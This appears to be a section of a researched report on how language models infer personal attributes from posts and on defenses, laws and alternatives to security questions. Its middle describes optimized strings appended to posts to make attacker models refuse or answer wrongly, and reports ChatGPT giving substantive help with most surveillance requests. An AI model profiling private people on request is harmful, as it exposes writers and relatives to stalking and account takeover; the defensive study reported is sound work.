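Even a writer who knows what to hide may give it away in conversation. Staab and colleagues had GPT-4 play a friendly chatbot that was secretly trying to learn a user's location, age and sex. GPT-4 also played the users, with instructions not to reveal these facts. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot's first guesses were right 59% of the time. For ethical reasons, the study didn't involve real users, who might be more or less guarded than GPT-4.

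### Why removing names and places isn't enough

Removing text that looks like personal information makes the inference less accurate but does not prevent it. Staab and colleagues ran the Reddit comments in their study through a commercial Microsoft tool, which replaced the places, names, organisations, events, dates, ages, numbers and sums of money it detected with asterisks, along with words such as "husband". GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86% to about 55%.

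The tool looks for particular kinds of words, while a model can use any word that some people use more than others. The hook-turn comment contains no place name, date or number, so the tool would probably leave it unchanged. It would probably also leave the "leh" at the end of a Singaporean's sentence.

The table shows GPT-4's combined accuracy on location, birthplace, age, occupation and income, grouped by how hard the labellers found each attribute to work out.

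| Hardness | Original comments | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (stated outright) | 85.0% | 43.9% |
| 2 | 78.2% | 59.2% |
| 3 | 77.9% | 64.2% |
| 4 (often needs an obscure fact) | 84.2% | 52.6% |
| 5 | 69.2% | 61.5% |

Masking helped most when the writer had stated the fact outright, but GPT-4 was still right 44% of the time, either because the tool had missed the statement or because the profile contained another clue. Masking also worked fairly well at level 4, where the clue is often the name of something local, such as an event. It made almost no difference at level 5, where accuracy fell from 69.2% to 61.5%, a difference of one answer out of 13.

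This test is from 2023, but newer systems also perform well without names. The agent that identified two thirds of the Hacker News users in 2026 worked from summaries that left out names and links.

### Rewriting a post until the guesses fail

A model that can find clues for an attacker can also find them for the writer. Adversarial anonymisation uses this ability in a loop:

1. A model reads the post, guesses the writer's attributes and explains which details led to each guess.
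2. A model rewrites those details and leaves the rest of the post alone.
3. The guessing model reads the new version and tries again, and the loop repeats for several rounds.

Repetition matters because posts often contain several clues to the same fact. If the first round removes a mention of a hook turn, the model may next guess from a mention of a packed tram, which the second round can remove. Repetition also helps when the model gives the wrong detail as its reason, because the next round will show that the edit didn't stop the guess.

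Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, compared a basic version of this loop with their own, TRACE. TRACE also gives the rewriting model a step-by-step account of how an attacker could infer the attribute, and a list of the words to which an open model gave the most weight, known as attention, when it was about to guess the attribute.

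The next table shows results for the 525 synthetic texts that Staab and colleagues released, with GPT-3.5 doing both the rewriting and the guessing. A language model scored the rewrites on whether they kept the meaning, read well and added nothing false.

| Version of the text | Correct first guesses | Quality of the rewrite (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.6% | Not applicable |
| Basic loop | 37.1% | 91.7 |
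| TRACE without the word list | 31.4% | 86.8 |
| TRACE | 26.9% | 80.8 |

The basic loop cut accuracy by about 30 points and quality by about 8. TRACE cut accuracy further, but quality fell by roughly one point for each additional point of accuracy removed.

A better rewriting model helps. When GPT-4o both rewrote the texts and inferred the attributes, its accuracy on the same texts fell from 71% to 26% with the basic loop and 27% with TRACE. On SynthPAI, the larger set of comments by invented people, it fell from 71% to 42% with the basic loop and 34% with TRACE.

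The loss of quality from GPT-4o's rewriting is harder to determine. Yan and colleagues report quality scores of 88.3 for the basic loop and 86.7 for TRACE, but the accuracy figures they give alongside these scores match those for the texts GPT-3.5 rewrote. If the scores are for GPT-4o's rewrites, the basic loop did slightly better than TRACE on both privacy and quality for the 525 texts.

First-guess accuracy also overstates the protection against someone who gets several tries at a security question. After TRACE, GPT-3.5's first guess was right 27% of the time, but one of its first three guesses was right 56% of the time.

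Attributes with few possible values, such as sex, account for part of that 56%. Rewriting protects places much better. When Llama 2 13B did the guessing, TRACE reduced its accuracy from 84% to 15% on birthplace and from 74% to 7% on location, but only from 51% to 41% on income. Birthplace matters most for security questions, so this is encouraging, but Llama 2 is an old and fairly weak model. A stronger one might still recognise the place.

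These tests used mostly short texts by invented people. A real person may have hundreds of posts that nobody rewrote, and in the GraphProfiler experiment, 73% of the correct inferences remained after the posts behind them were deleted. The writer also has to show the original text to whoever runs the rewriting model, unless the model runs on the writer's own computer.

Some posts can't survive the process at all. A request for a good dentist in Leeds is useless without "Leeds".

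### Text that makes a model refuse

An attacker's model can still guess at a writer's personal attributes after the post is rewritten. Yan and colleagues also tried to stop the model from answering by adding a short string of text to the end of the post. A program changes random parts of the string and keeps the changes that make the model more likely to begin its reply with a refusal. The program needs the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, so the researchers built their strings with openly available models.

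On the 525 texts, the string alone reduced Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 54% to 2% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 57% to zero. Combined with TRACE, it kept the accuracy of all four open models in the main test below 5% on both sets of texts. An attacker who guessed at random after each refusal would still have been right about 13% to 16% of the time.

The method worked less well on Qwen2.5 7B, which tended to start with a refusal and then answer anyway. For this model, the researchers looked for strings that led it to a wrong answer, such as "male" for a woman. These strings reduced its accuracy from 58% to 10%.

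The significance of these numbers depends on the attacker. Yan and colleagues assume an attacker who sends a model a request containing the whole post, including the string. The writer controls the post but not the request or the model. The researchers varied the request in 100 ways, and the strings still usually produced refusals. A string built for three Llama models also worked on two newer ones that were not used to build it.

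But the attacker may use a very different model. The main results for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the more capable models, cover rewriting only. TRACE alone left Gemini with 24% accuracy on the 525 texts and 35% on SynthPAI.

The string also has to reach the model intact. The Hacker News experiment began by summarising each user's posts, and a summary would probably leave it out. Other readers would see the string too. Yan and colleagues measured posts with and without it as about 98% similar in meaning, but this doesn't show whether people would tolerate odd text at the end of every post.

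I'd expect the rewriting to last longer than the string, because a clue that is no longer in the text can't help any model.

### False clues and other people's posts

Writers could also plant false details, but a decoy test by Paleka and colleagues on one volunteer gives little support for this. According to 爱范儿, they wanted to mislead the agent or use up its budget, and planted only details that they could later reverse and that other people were unlikely to notice. None of the decoys fooled the agent, and the only one that had any effect added about $5 in checking costs, at the average price of a dossier.

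The decoys may even have backfired, since anyone who read the dossier would have learned that the person was trying to hide something. A false identity kept up for years might work better, but it would also mislead friends and employers.

Writers also cannot control what their relatives and friends publish, and investigating a writer can expose those people too. Antipov reports that one volunteer's dossier contained information about a relative in a psychiatric institution. The volunteer had agreed to the investigation, but there is no sign that the relative had.

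Deleting unused accounts and tightening privacy settings still reduces what a stranger can find. 爱范儿 recommends both, but points out that nobody can foresee how someone will read an ordinary post in ten years.

### What platforms can limit

A platform can make its posts harder to collect in bulk by requiring visitors to log in, limiting how many pages they can open, charging for large amounts of data, or hiding old posts from strangers. These limits seriously hinder someone who wants the histories of a million users, but do much less to stop someone who wants to read about one person, because a few dozen page views look like ordinary browsing.

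Limits also don't affect data that has already been copied from the site. The comments in the 2023 Reddit experiment came from Pushshift, an archive of Reddit posts, and Staab and colleagues note that a version of it is publicly available on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. Deleting one of those comments from Reddit today doesn't remove it from the copies.

Platforms could also warn people before they post. *Beyond PII* argues for safeguards that account for inference. A site could run a model on each draft and show the writer what the draft reveals, which would help people who don't notice the clues they leave. However, the site would then be inferring personal attributes about all its users, and users would have to trust it not to keep the results.

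### What developers can refuse

Developers can train models to refuse requests to profile people, but in 2023 few models refused them. In the Reddit experiment, refusal rates ranged from zero for Meta's models to 10.7% for Google's. Many of Google's refusals involved comments on sensitive subjects such as domestic violence, so a different safety filter may have caused them.

Requests to infer personal attributes are hard to refuse because they often look harmless. A historian who asks a model where and when someone wrote an unsigned letter relies on the same ability as a stalker does. Yan and colleagues argue that developers can't remove this ability without making their models less useful.

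*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) tested the public version of ChatGPT between March and May 2026. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of 55 plainly worded surveillance requests, or 60%. Hussain coded the answers by hand and did not count a refusal with only general remarks as substantive help. An automated classifier produced a figure of 57%.

The 60% applies only to this set of requests, each of which ChatGPT answered once. The set covers seven kinds of surveillance, from camera networks to censorship, and Hussain did not design it to represent what people usually ask. Many of the requests were for designs, advice or code, so the figure doesn't measure how often ChatGPT would profile a real person. OpenAI doesn't disclose which version of the model visitors to the site get, which makes the test hard to repeat.

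Commercial assistants may be more careful when asked to profile a named person. In *Consent-Based LLM-OSINT for Person Profile Compilation*, Lin, Pi and colleagues found that Claude and ChatGPT's deep research feature often refused such requests. The researchers then built their own system from language models and search tools. Given only a name, it compiled detailed profiles of consenting team members from public sources. Lin and colleagues describe their findings as qualitative, so they can't show how common refusals are.

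Refusals have proved unreliable in general because users can often get round them. They probably stop a curious neighbour more often than someone able to build a system like this one. They protect writers even less when a model is openly available, since the developer can't see what people do with it on their own computers.

A company that runs its own model can also watch for misuse and close accounts. Hussain cites the example of OpenAI, which in February 2025 banned accounts it attributed to China. Their users had asked ChatGPT to help debug a tool meant to monitor social media for human rights demonstrations. A ban like this depends on recognising a pattern of use, and a single question about where a writer grew up is unlikely to stand out.

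爱范儿 reports that Paleka and colleagues want developers to test new models before release for their ability to investigate ordinary people, as they already do for cyberattacks. In the final questionnaire, 42% of their volunteers said that AI assistants should usually refuse to profile people, and 14% said that they should usually help.

### What the law covers

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person." Both a public post and a birthplace that a model infers from it can be personal data under this definition. A company that collects public posts therefore needs a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest that the person's rights don't override. It usually must also tell people what it is doing.

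Privacy law may still cover a post written under a pseudonym, because the writer may be identifiable. Staab and colleagues cite 2002 research that found a few attributes, such as location, gender and date of birth, are enough to single out half of the US population. They conclude that all eight attributes in their experiment count as personal data. They consider the definitions in US law less rigorous.

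The GDPR has stricter rules for sensitive data, including data about health, religion, political opinions, ethnic origin and sexual orientation. Companies may not process such data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that information can be sensitive even if it reveals these details only indirectly. The case concerned publishing the name of a person's partner online, from which readers could infer the person's sexual orientation.

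Another exception covers sensitive data that people have clearly made public themselves. It probably applies to someone who announces their religion in a public post, but probably not to someone whose religion only a model could work out from their remarks about food and holidays.

Most answers to security questions, such as a pet's name or a first school, are ordinary personal data, although a mother's maiden name may suggest an ethnic origin. A company could therefore try to justify inferring ordinary data by its legitimate interests, without meeting the stricter conditions for sensitive categories.

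These rules work best against organisations that regulators can find. A company has an address, business records and income, and regulators can fine it up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher, for the most serious breaches of the GDPR. Someone who breaks into accounts is already committing a crime and hiding from the police, so another offence is unlikely to deter them.

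The law can still make a criminal's work harder by restricting the companies that supply data. The agent built by Paleka and colleagues used commercial databases, including some that search old leaks. If regulators closed such services or limited who could use them, answers would be harder to look up or buy, but an attacker could still infer a birthplace from public posts.

Governments can exempt themselves from the rules they write. Privacy International, a campaign group that argues for tighter control, says in *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* that governments that regulate AI still exempt intelligence agencies from many of the rules, and uses Britain as its example. Paleka and colleagues also warn that without legal limits, AI will give governments unprecedented power over people's speech and privacy.

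## What should replace questions about personal facts?

A service can make a birthplace useless to an attacker by no longer accepting it as proof of identity, while writers, platforms and lawmakers can only make it harder to find or infer. US federal agencies are now supposed to do this under government guidelines, but some still ask such questions, partly because every replacement locks some people out.

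### What the US guidelines forbid

The fourth revision of NIST's Digital Identity Guidelines, published in 2025, rejects security questions both for identity proofing, when a service first establishes who someone is, and for authentication, when that person logs in again.

*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025) states that knowledge-based checks "SHALL NOT be used for identity verification." Applicants must prove who they are in another way, such as by returning a code the service sends them, logging in to an online bank account, reporting the amount of a tiny payment the service made into their bank account, or showing a face that matches the photo on their ID.

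Under the 2017 edition, agencies could still use the questions to link one piece of evidence to a person if the identity check wasn't critical, according to *Data Protection* (2019), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The 2025 wording has no such exception.

NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* forbids services from prompting users to use security questions when choosing a password. It lists passwords, one-time codes and recovery codes among the secrets for logging in and recovering accounts, but not security answers.

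NIST had already dropped security questions as a login method in an earlier edition, for reasons unrelated to AI. NIST's *Authenticators and Verifiers* explains that the answers are often "private but not secret" and that people give the same ones to several sites. The answers are also harder to store safely than passwords. A service can store a password as a hash, which only an exact match reproduces. But someone who registered "Central High" may later type "Central High School", which produces a different hash. To accept both, the service usually has to keep the original answer, which a thief who copies the database can read.

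Language models make the first problem worse, because they help strangers obtain private facts. They make little difference to the other two.

The NIST guidelines apply to US federal agencies, except for national security systems. Other organisations can follow them voluntarily, so they don't prohibit a bank from asking for the name of a customer's first pet. GAO reported in 2019 that the White House budget office gave agencies one year to adopt new NIST guidance. If that still applies, the deadline for adopting the fourth revision passed in July 2026.

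Britain's government has moved in the other direction by adding questions to One Login in 2026.

### Phone numbers

Many services text users a code instead of asking a question, but whoever controls the phone number receives the code. In a SIM swap, a criminal persuades the phone company to move the victim's number to a new SIM card and then receives the victim's codes. If the phone company checks callers by asking for their mother's maiden name, accounts protected by texted codes still depend on a security question.

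US regulations already restrict how phone companies use personal facts to verify customers. *Privacy of Customer Information* (eCFR, current to June 2026) bars them from relying on "readily available biographical information" before they let a customer into an online account, or as a backup for a forgotten password. The term covers facts from a customer's life history, and the examples include a mother's maiden name, home address and date of birth. City of birth isn't among the examples but presumably counts too.

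In 2023 the telecoms regulator, the FCC, also adopted rules on SIM swaps. According to the Federal Register (2023), phone companies must authenticate customers securely before moving a number and notify them immediately when someone requests a move. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023) reports that the FCC considered biographical facts, account details, recent payments and call records insecure for this purpose. The FCC did not prescribe specific authentication methods, partly because phone companies might then use only those.

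However, TLP's *FCC Amends SIM Swapping/Port-Out Fraud Compliance Date* (2024) explains that in July 2024 the FCC waived compliance with all these rules until the budget office had reviewed the parts that involve collecting information. The waiver had no end date, so the 2023 decision doesn't show that phone companies have stopped asking for biographical facts before a SIM change.

### Who still asks the questions

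GAO examined six federal agencies that served millions of people online. Two had recently stopped using the questions. One, the tax agency, now checked phone numbers and sent codes to users of Get Transcript, the service thieves had broken into in 2015. The other was the General Services Administration, which runs Login.gov, a shared login for government websites.

The other four agencies still used dynamic questions. A credit bureau wrote each question from the applicant's credit file, which the agency never saw. The bureau sent the question to the agency's website with a list of options, then checked the applicant's answer.

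GAO told the four agencies to plan an end to the questions, and it now lists all its recommendations as implemented. The Postal Service introduced a replacement for the questions in its mail-preview service, but the health insurance, Social Security and veterans' agencies met the recommendation just by producing a plan.

At least two of those three agencies were still asking the questions years later. CMS runs HealthCare.gov, and in September 2025 its *Verifying your Identity in the Marketplace* told people applying for health insurance on the site to expect multiple-choice questions based on their credit reports. The topics range from loan amounts, which rarely leave a public trace, to past employers and home counties, which are easier to infer.

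Most people who buy insurance through this marketplace get help from a broker or agent, and CMS is tightening the checks on those applications. CMS's *EDE Change Request (CR) 109* (2026) gives brokers' platforms until 12 October 2026 to require identity proofing for applications it classes as high-risk, including all new ones. The platforms can use a company that meets the NIST guidelines or a service from the credit bureau Experian. CMS calls the Experian service a "risk based alternative" but doesn't specify whether it uses questions.

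The Social Security Administration's *What to Know about Proving Your Identity* (2025) calls knowledge-based questions "antiquated" and says criminals get past them with personal information, often found on the dark web. Yet the agency still asks them by phone. *How to Verify Your Identity With Social Security*, from AARP, an organisation for older Americans, says that callers without an online account have no other way to prove their identity by phone. Callers with an account can generate a one-time code instead, and must do so to change the bank account that receives their benefits.

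Even the rule on changing bank details has been unclear. In July 2025 the Social Security Administration said in a regulatory filing that the code was optional for these changes, but staff instructions still required it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA said it removed strict ID requirements on its phone line* (2025).

These cases come from US government services, which publish their procedures. They don't show how many banks, shops and websites still use security questions.

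### Why agencies keep them

The Social Security Administration tried to stop checking identities by phone in March 2025. People who wanted to claim benefits or change their bank details would have had to go online or visit an office. The agency backed down after protests. It then planned to require the one-time code for four more tasks and estimated that this would send millions of people to its offices. It dropped that plan too, Nextgov/FCW reports. Critics had warned that the checks would be hardest on people who were uncomfortable with technology, had trouble travelling or lived far from an office.

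The US health department made the same argument in 2019, when it refused to stop using the questions on HealthCare.gov. It objected that rural applicants would have to travel too far for an in-person check, according to FedScoop. Officials also told GAO that their users preferred the questions to any available alternative, and that some applicants had no mobile phone the agency could check. GAO replied that the NIST guidelines make no exception for cost.

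Strict identity checks can keep people from benefits they are entitled to. *Remote Identity Proofing*, from the Washington think tank CBPP, makes this argument about Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. A wrongly rejected applicant may go without medical care, while a wrongly accepted impostor may steal someone's data or money. An agency that looks only at fraud will overlook the applicants it wrongly rejects.

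Medicare, the public health insurance mainly for older people, shows how an agency can offer alternatives. Biometric Update reports that users of Medicare's website can verify their identity through the private companies ID.me and Clear or the government's Login.gov. According to SC Media, people without smartphones can use public computers or have their identity checked in person, and can still get general information by phone.

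For a private company, the questions also save money on support calls. Suppose, using invented figures, that a service has a million users, 5% of them lock themselves out each year, and each support call costs $10. Without automatic recovery, the calls would cost $500,000 a year. If 60% of those locked-out users remembered their answers, as Google's English-speaking US users did, the questions would save $300,000 a year. The company keeps that saving, but users bear much of the harm from break-ins.

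Agencies that keep the questions often add other protections. In 2019 the Social Security Administration limited the number of attempts and the time allowed, so that impostors couldn't research the answers during the check. A time limit does little against someone who has already had a model compile a dossier on the victim.

### What each replacement gets wrong

A passkey replaces a password with a pair of cryptographic keys. The user's device keeps the private key, and the website stores the public one. At login, the website sends a random number. The user unlocks the device, which signs the number with the private key, and the website checks the signature with the public key. The process uses no facts about the user's life. It also resists fake websites, because the passkey works only with the real website's address.

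But passkeys don't solve account recovery, the main use of security questions. Someone who loses their only phone may lose the passkey with it. Apple, Google and several password managers can sync passkeys to a person's other devices, but an intruder who takes over the syncing account may then get into many others. If a website lets people answer a security question after losing a passkey, an intruder who can work out the answer doesn't need the passkey.

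Recovery codes are random codes that the user saves in advance, perhaps on paper. The NIST guidelines require saved codes to have at least six digits, and each code can work only once. An attacker with three guesses at a random six-digit code has a 0.0003% chance of success, however much they have read about the user. But people lose the paper, or save the codes in the account they will need to recover. They can also type a code into a fake website.

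Some services send a recovery code when the user needs one. NIST forbids services from emailing login codes but lets them email recovery codes, so someone who breaks into a mailbox can still use it to take over other accounts.

If a website insists on a security question, the user can register a random answer and keep it in a password manager. Twelve random lower-case letters give about 56 bits of protection, compared with 1.9 bits for the birthplace in the earlier example once the attacker had read the user's posts. But a user who loses access to the password manager loses both the password and the answer. On the phone, an impostor might say "I just typed a lot of random letters" and find a clerk who accepts that. A few random words make that bluff harder and are easier to read aloud. Random answers don't work for dynamic questions, because the service takes the answers from records.

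A trusted contact is someone the user has chosen in advance to help recover the account, for example by receiving a code and passing it on. This suits people without a smartphone or identity documents. The NIST guidelines also allow someone to vouch for an applicant during identity proofing. But an attacker can try to trick the contact, and an AI agent that is good at finding relatives can suggest whom to call. The contact may also become the attacker, for example if a spouse chosen five years ago is now a hostile ex-spouse. Requiring two contacts to agree reduces both risks but makes recovery slower.

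Document checks compare a photo of an ID card or passport with a picture of the applicant's face. People without a valid ID or a suitable camera can't use them. Criminals can submit forged documents or feed a fake video into the check, so Temoshok and colleagues include requirements for detecting both. The company may also keep copies of the pictures, and a customer can't change their face after a leak. Having a trained employee check the document in person gives stronger assurance, but it requires paying for an office, and the applicant has to travel there. Codes sent by post require neither a smartphone nor a trip, but they take days to arrive.

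*Account Recovery* (Saxe, 2021) also lists two less obvious options: making access hard to lose, and offering no recovery at all. The first is the better place to start, because a person with passkeys on two devices and a recovery code on paper would have to lose all three before a service needed to ask them personal questions. Essential services, such as health insurance, also need an option for people who have none of these, and a code sent by post or an in-person check is safer than a question about a past address.

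### A question about last week's book

People who know each other may also need to check who is calling, because software can now imitate a voice. In July 2024, Bloomberg reported that a Ferrari executive had received WhatsApp messages about a confidential acquisition, apparently from the company's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. A caller then convincingly imitated Vigna's southern Italian accent. The executive became suspicious, partly because the voice sounded slightly mechanical. When the executive asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, the caller hung up.

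A question about Vigna's birthplace would probably not have exposed the caller, because the press publishes such facts about chief executives. For a less famous person, a model might have inferred the answer from old posts. The book recommendation was only days old, which left little time for it to reach a website or database. The executive also chose the question during the call, so the caller couldn't prepare. The caller would have had to guess from thousands of plausible titles and couldn't count on a second try.

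Whether anyone has written the memory down matters more than how recent it is. If Vigna had recommended the book on LinkedIn, an agent could have found the post within minutes. An old memory can work just as well if only two people know it, but that is harder to be sure of when they have had ten years to retell it. The question also needs many possible answers. An impostor has an even chance of guessing the answer to "Did we have lunch on Tuesday?" and could answer "What did we eat?" with a common food such as pizza.

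The real Vigna might have forgotten the book, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that the caller is an impostor. The safest response is to hang up and call the person back on a number already known to be theirs.

A shared memory can leak through a chat, an email, an automatic transcript of a meeting, or someone else who was in the room. An intruder who has been reading the executive's mailbox may know about the book. An impostor could also call the real Vigna at the same time, pretend to be the executive, and pass the question on.

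The Ferrari case became news because the question worked, so we can't infer from it how often such questions fail. The method is also of little use to a bank, which shares no memories with its customers. The closest a bank can come is to ask about a recent payment, but the FCC considers such questions insecure for SIM swaps because other people may be able to find out the answer.

### A word agreed in advance

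In December 2024, the FBI advised families to agree on a secret word or phrase to verify each other's identity. A code word requires less quick thinking than a question about a shared memory. A grandfather who gets a call at night from a crying caller who claims to be his grandson may not think of a good question, but he can ask for the word. It also works for relatives who haven't spoken for months and have no recent shared memories to ask about.

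However, the whole family has to protect the same secret for years. If one child tells it to an impostor, the impostor can use it on every other relative, whereas a leaked memory compromises only one question. Families may also put the word in a group chat, where anyone who gets into one member's phone can read it. Or they may choose the dog's name, which a model might find in a public post. They may also forget the word because they rarely need it.

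A family can avoid most of these problems by agreeing in person on two random words and changing them after each use. Only the caller should say the words, because an impostor may try "You first, so I know it's really you", and a frightened relative who complies gives the secret away.
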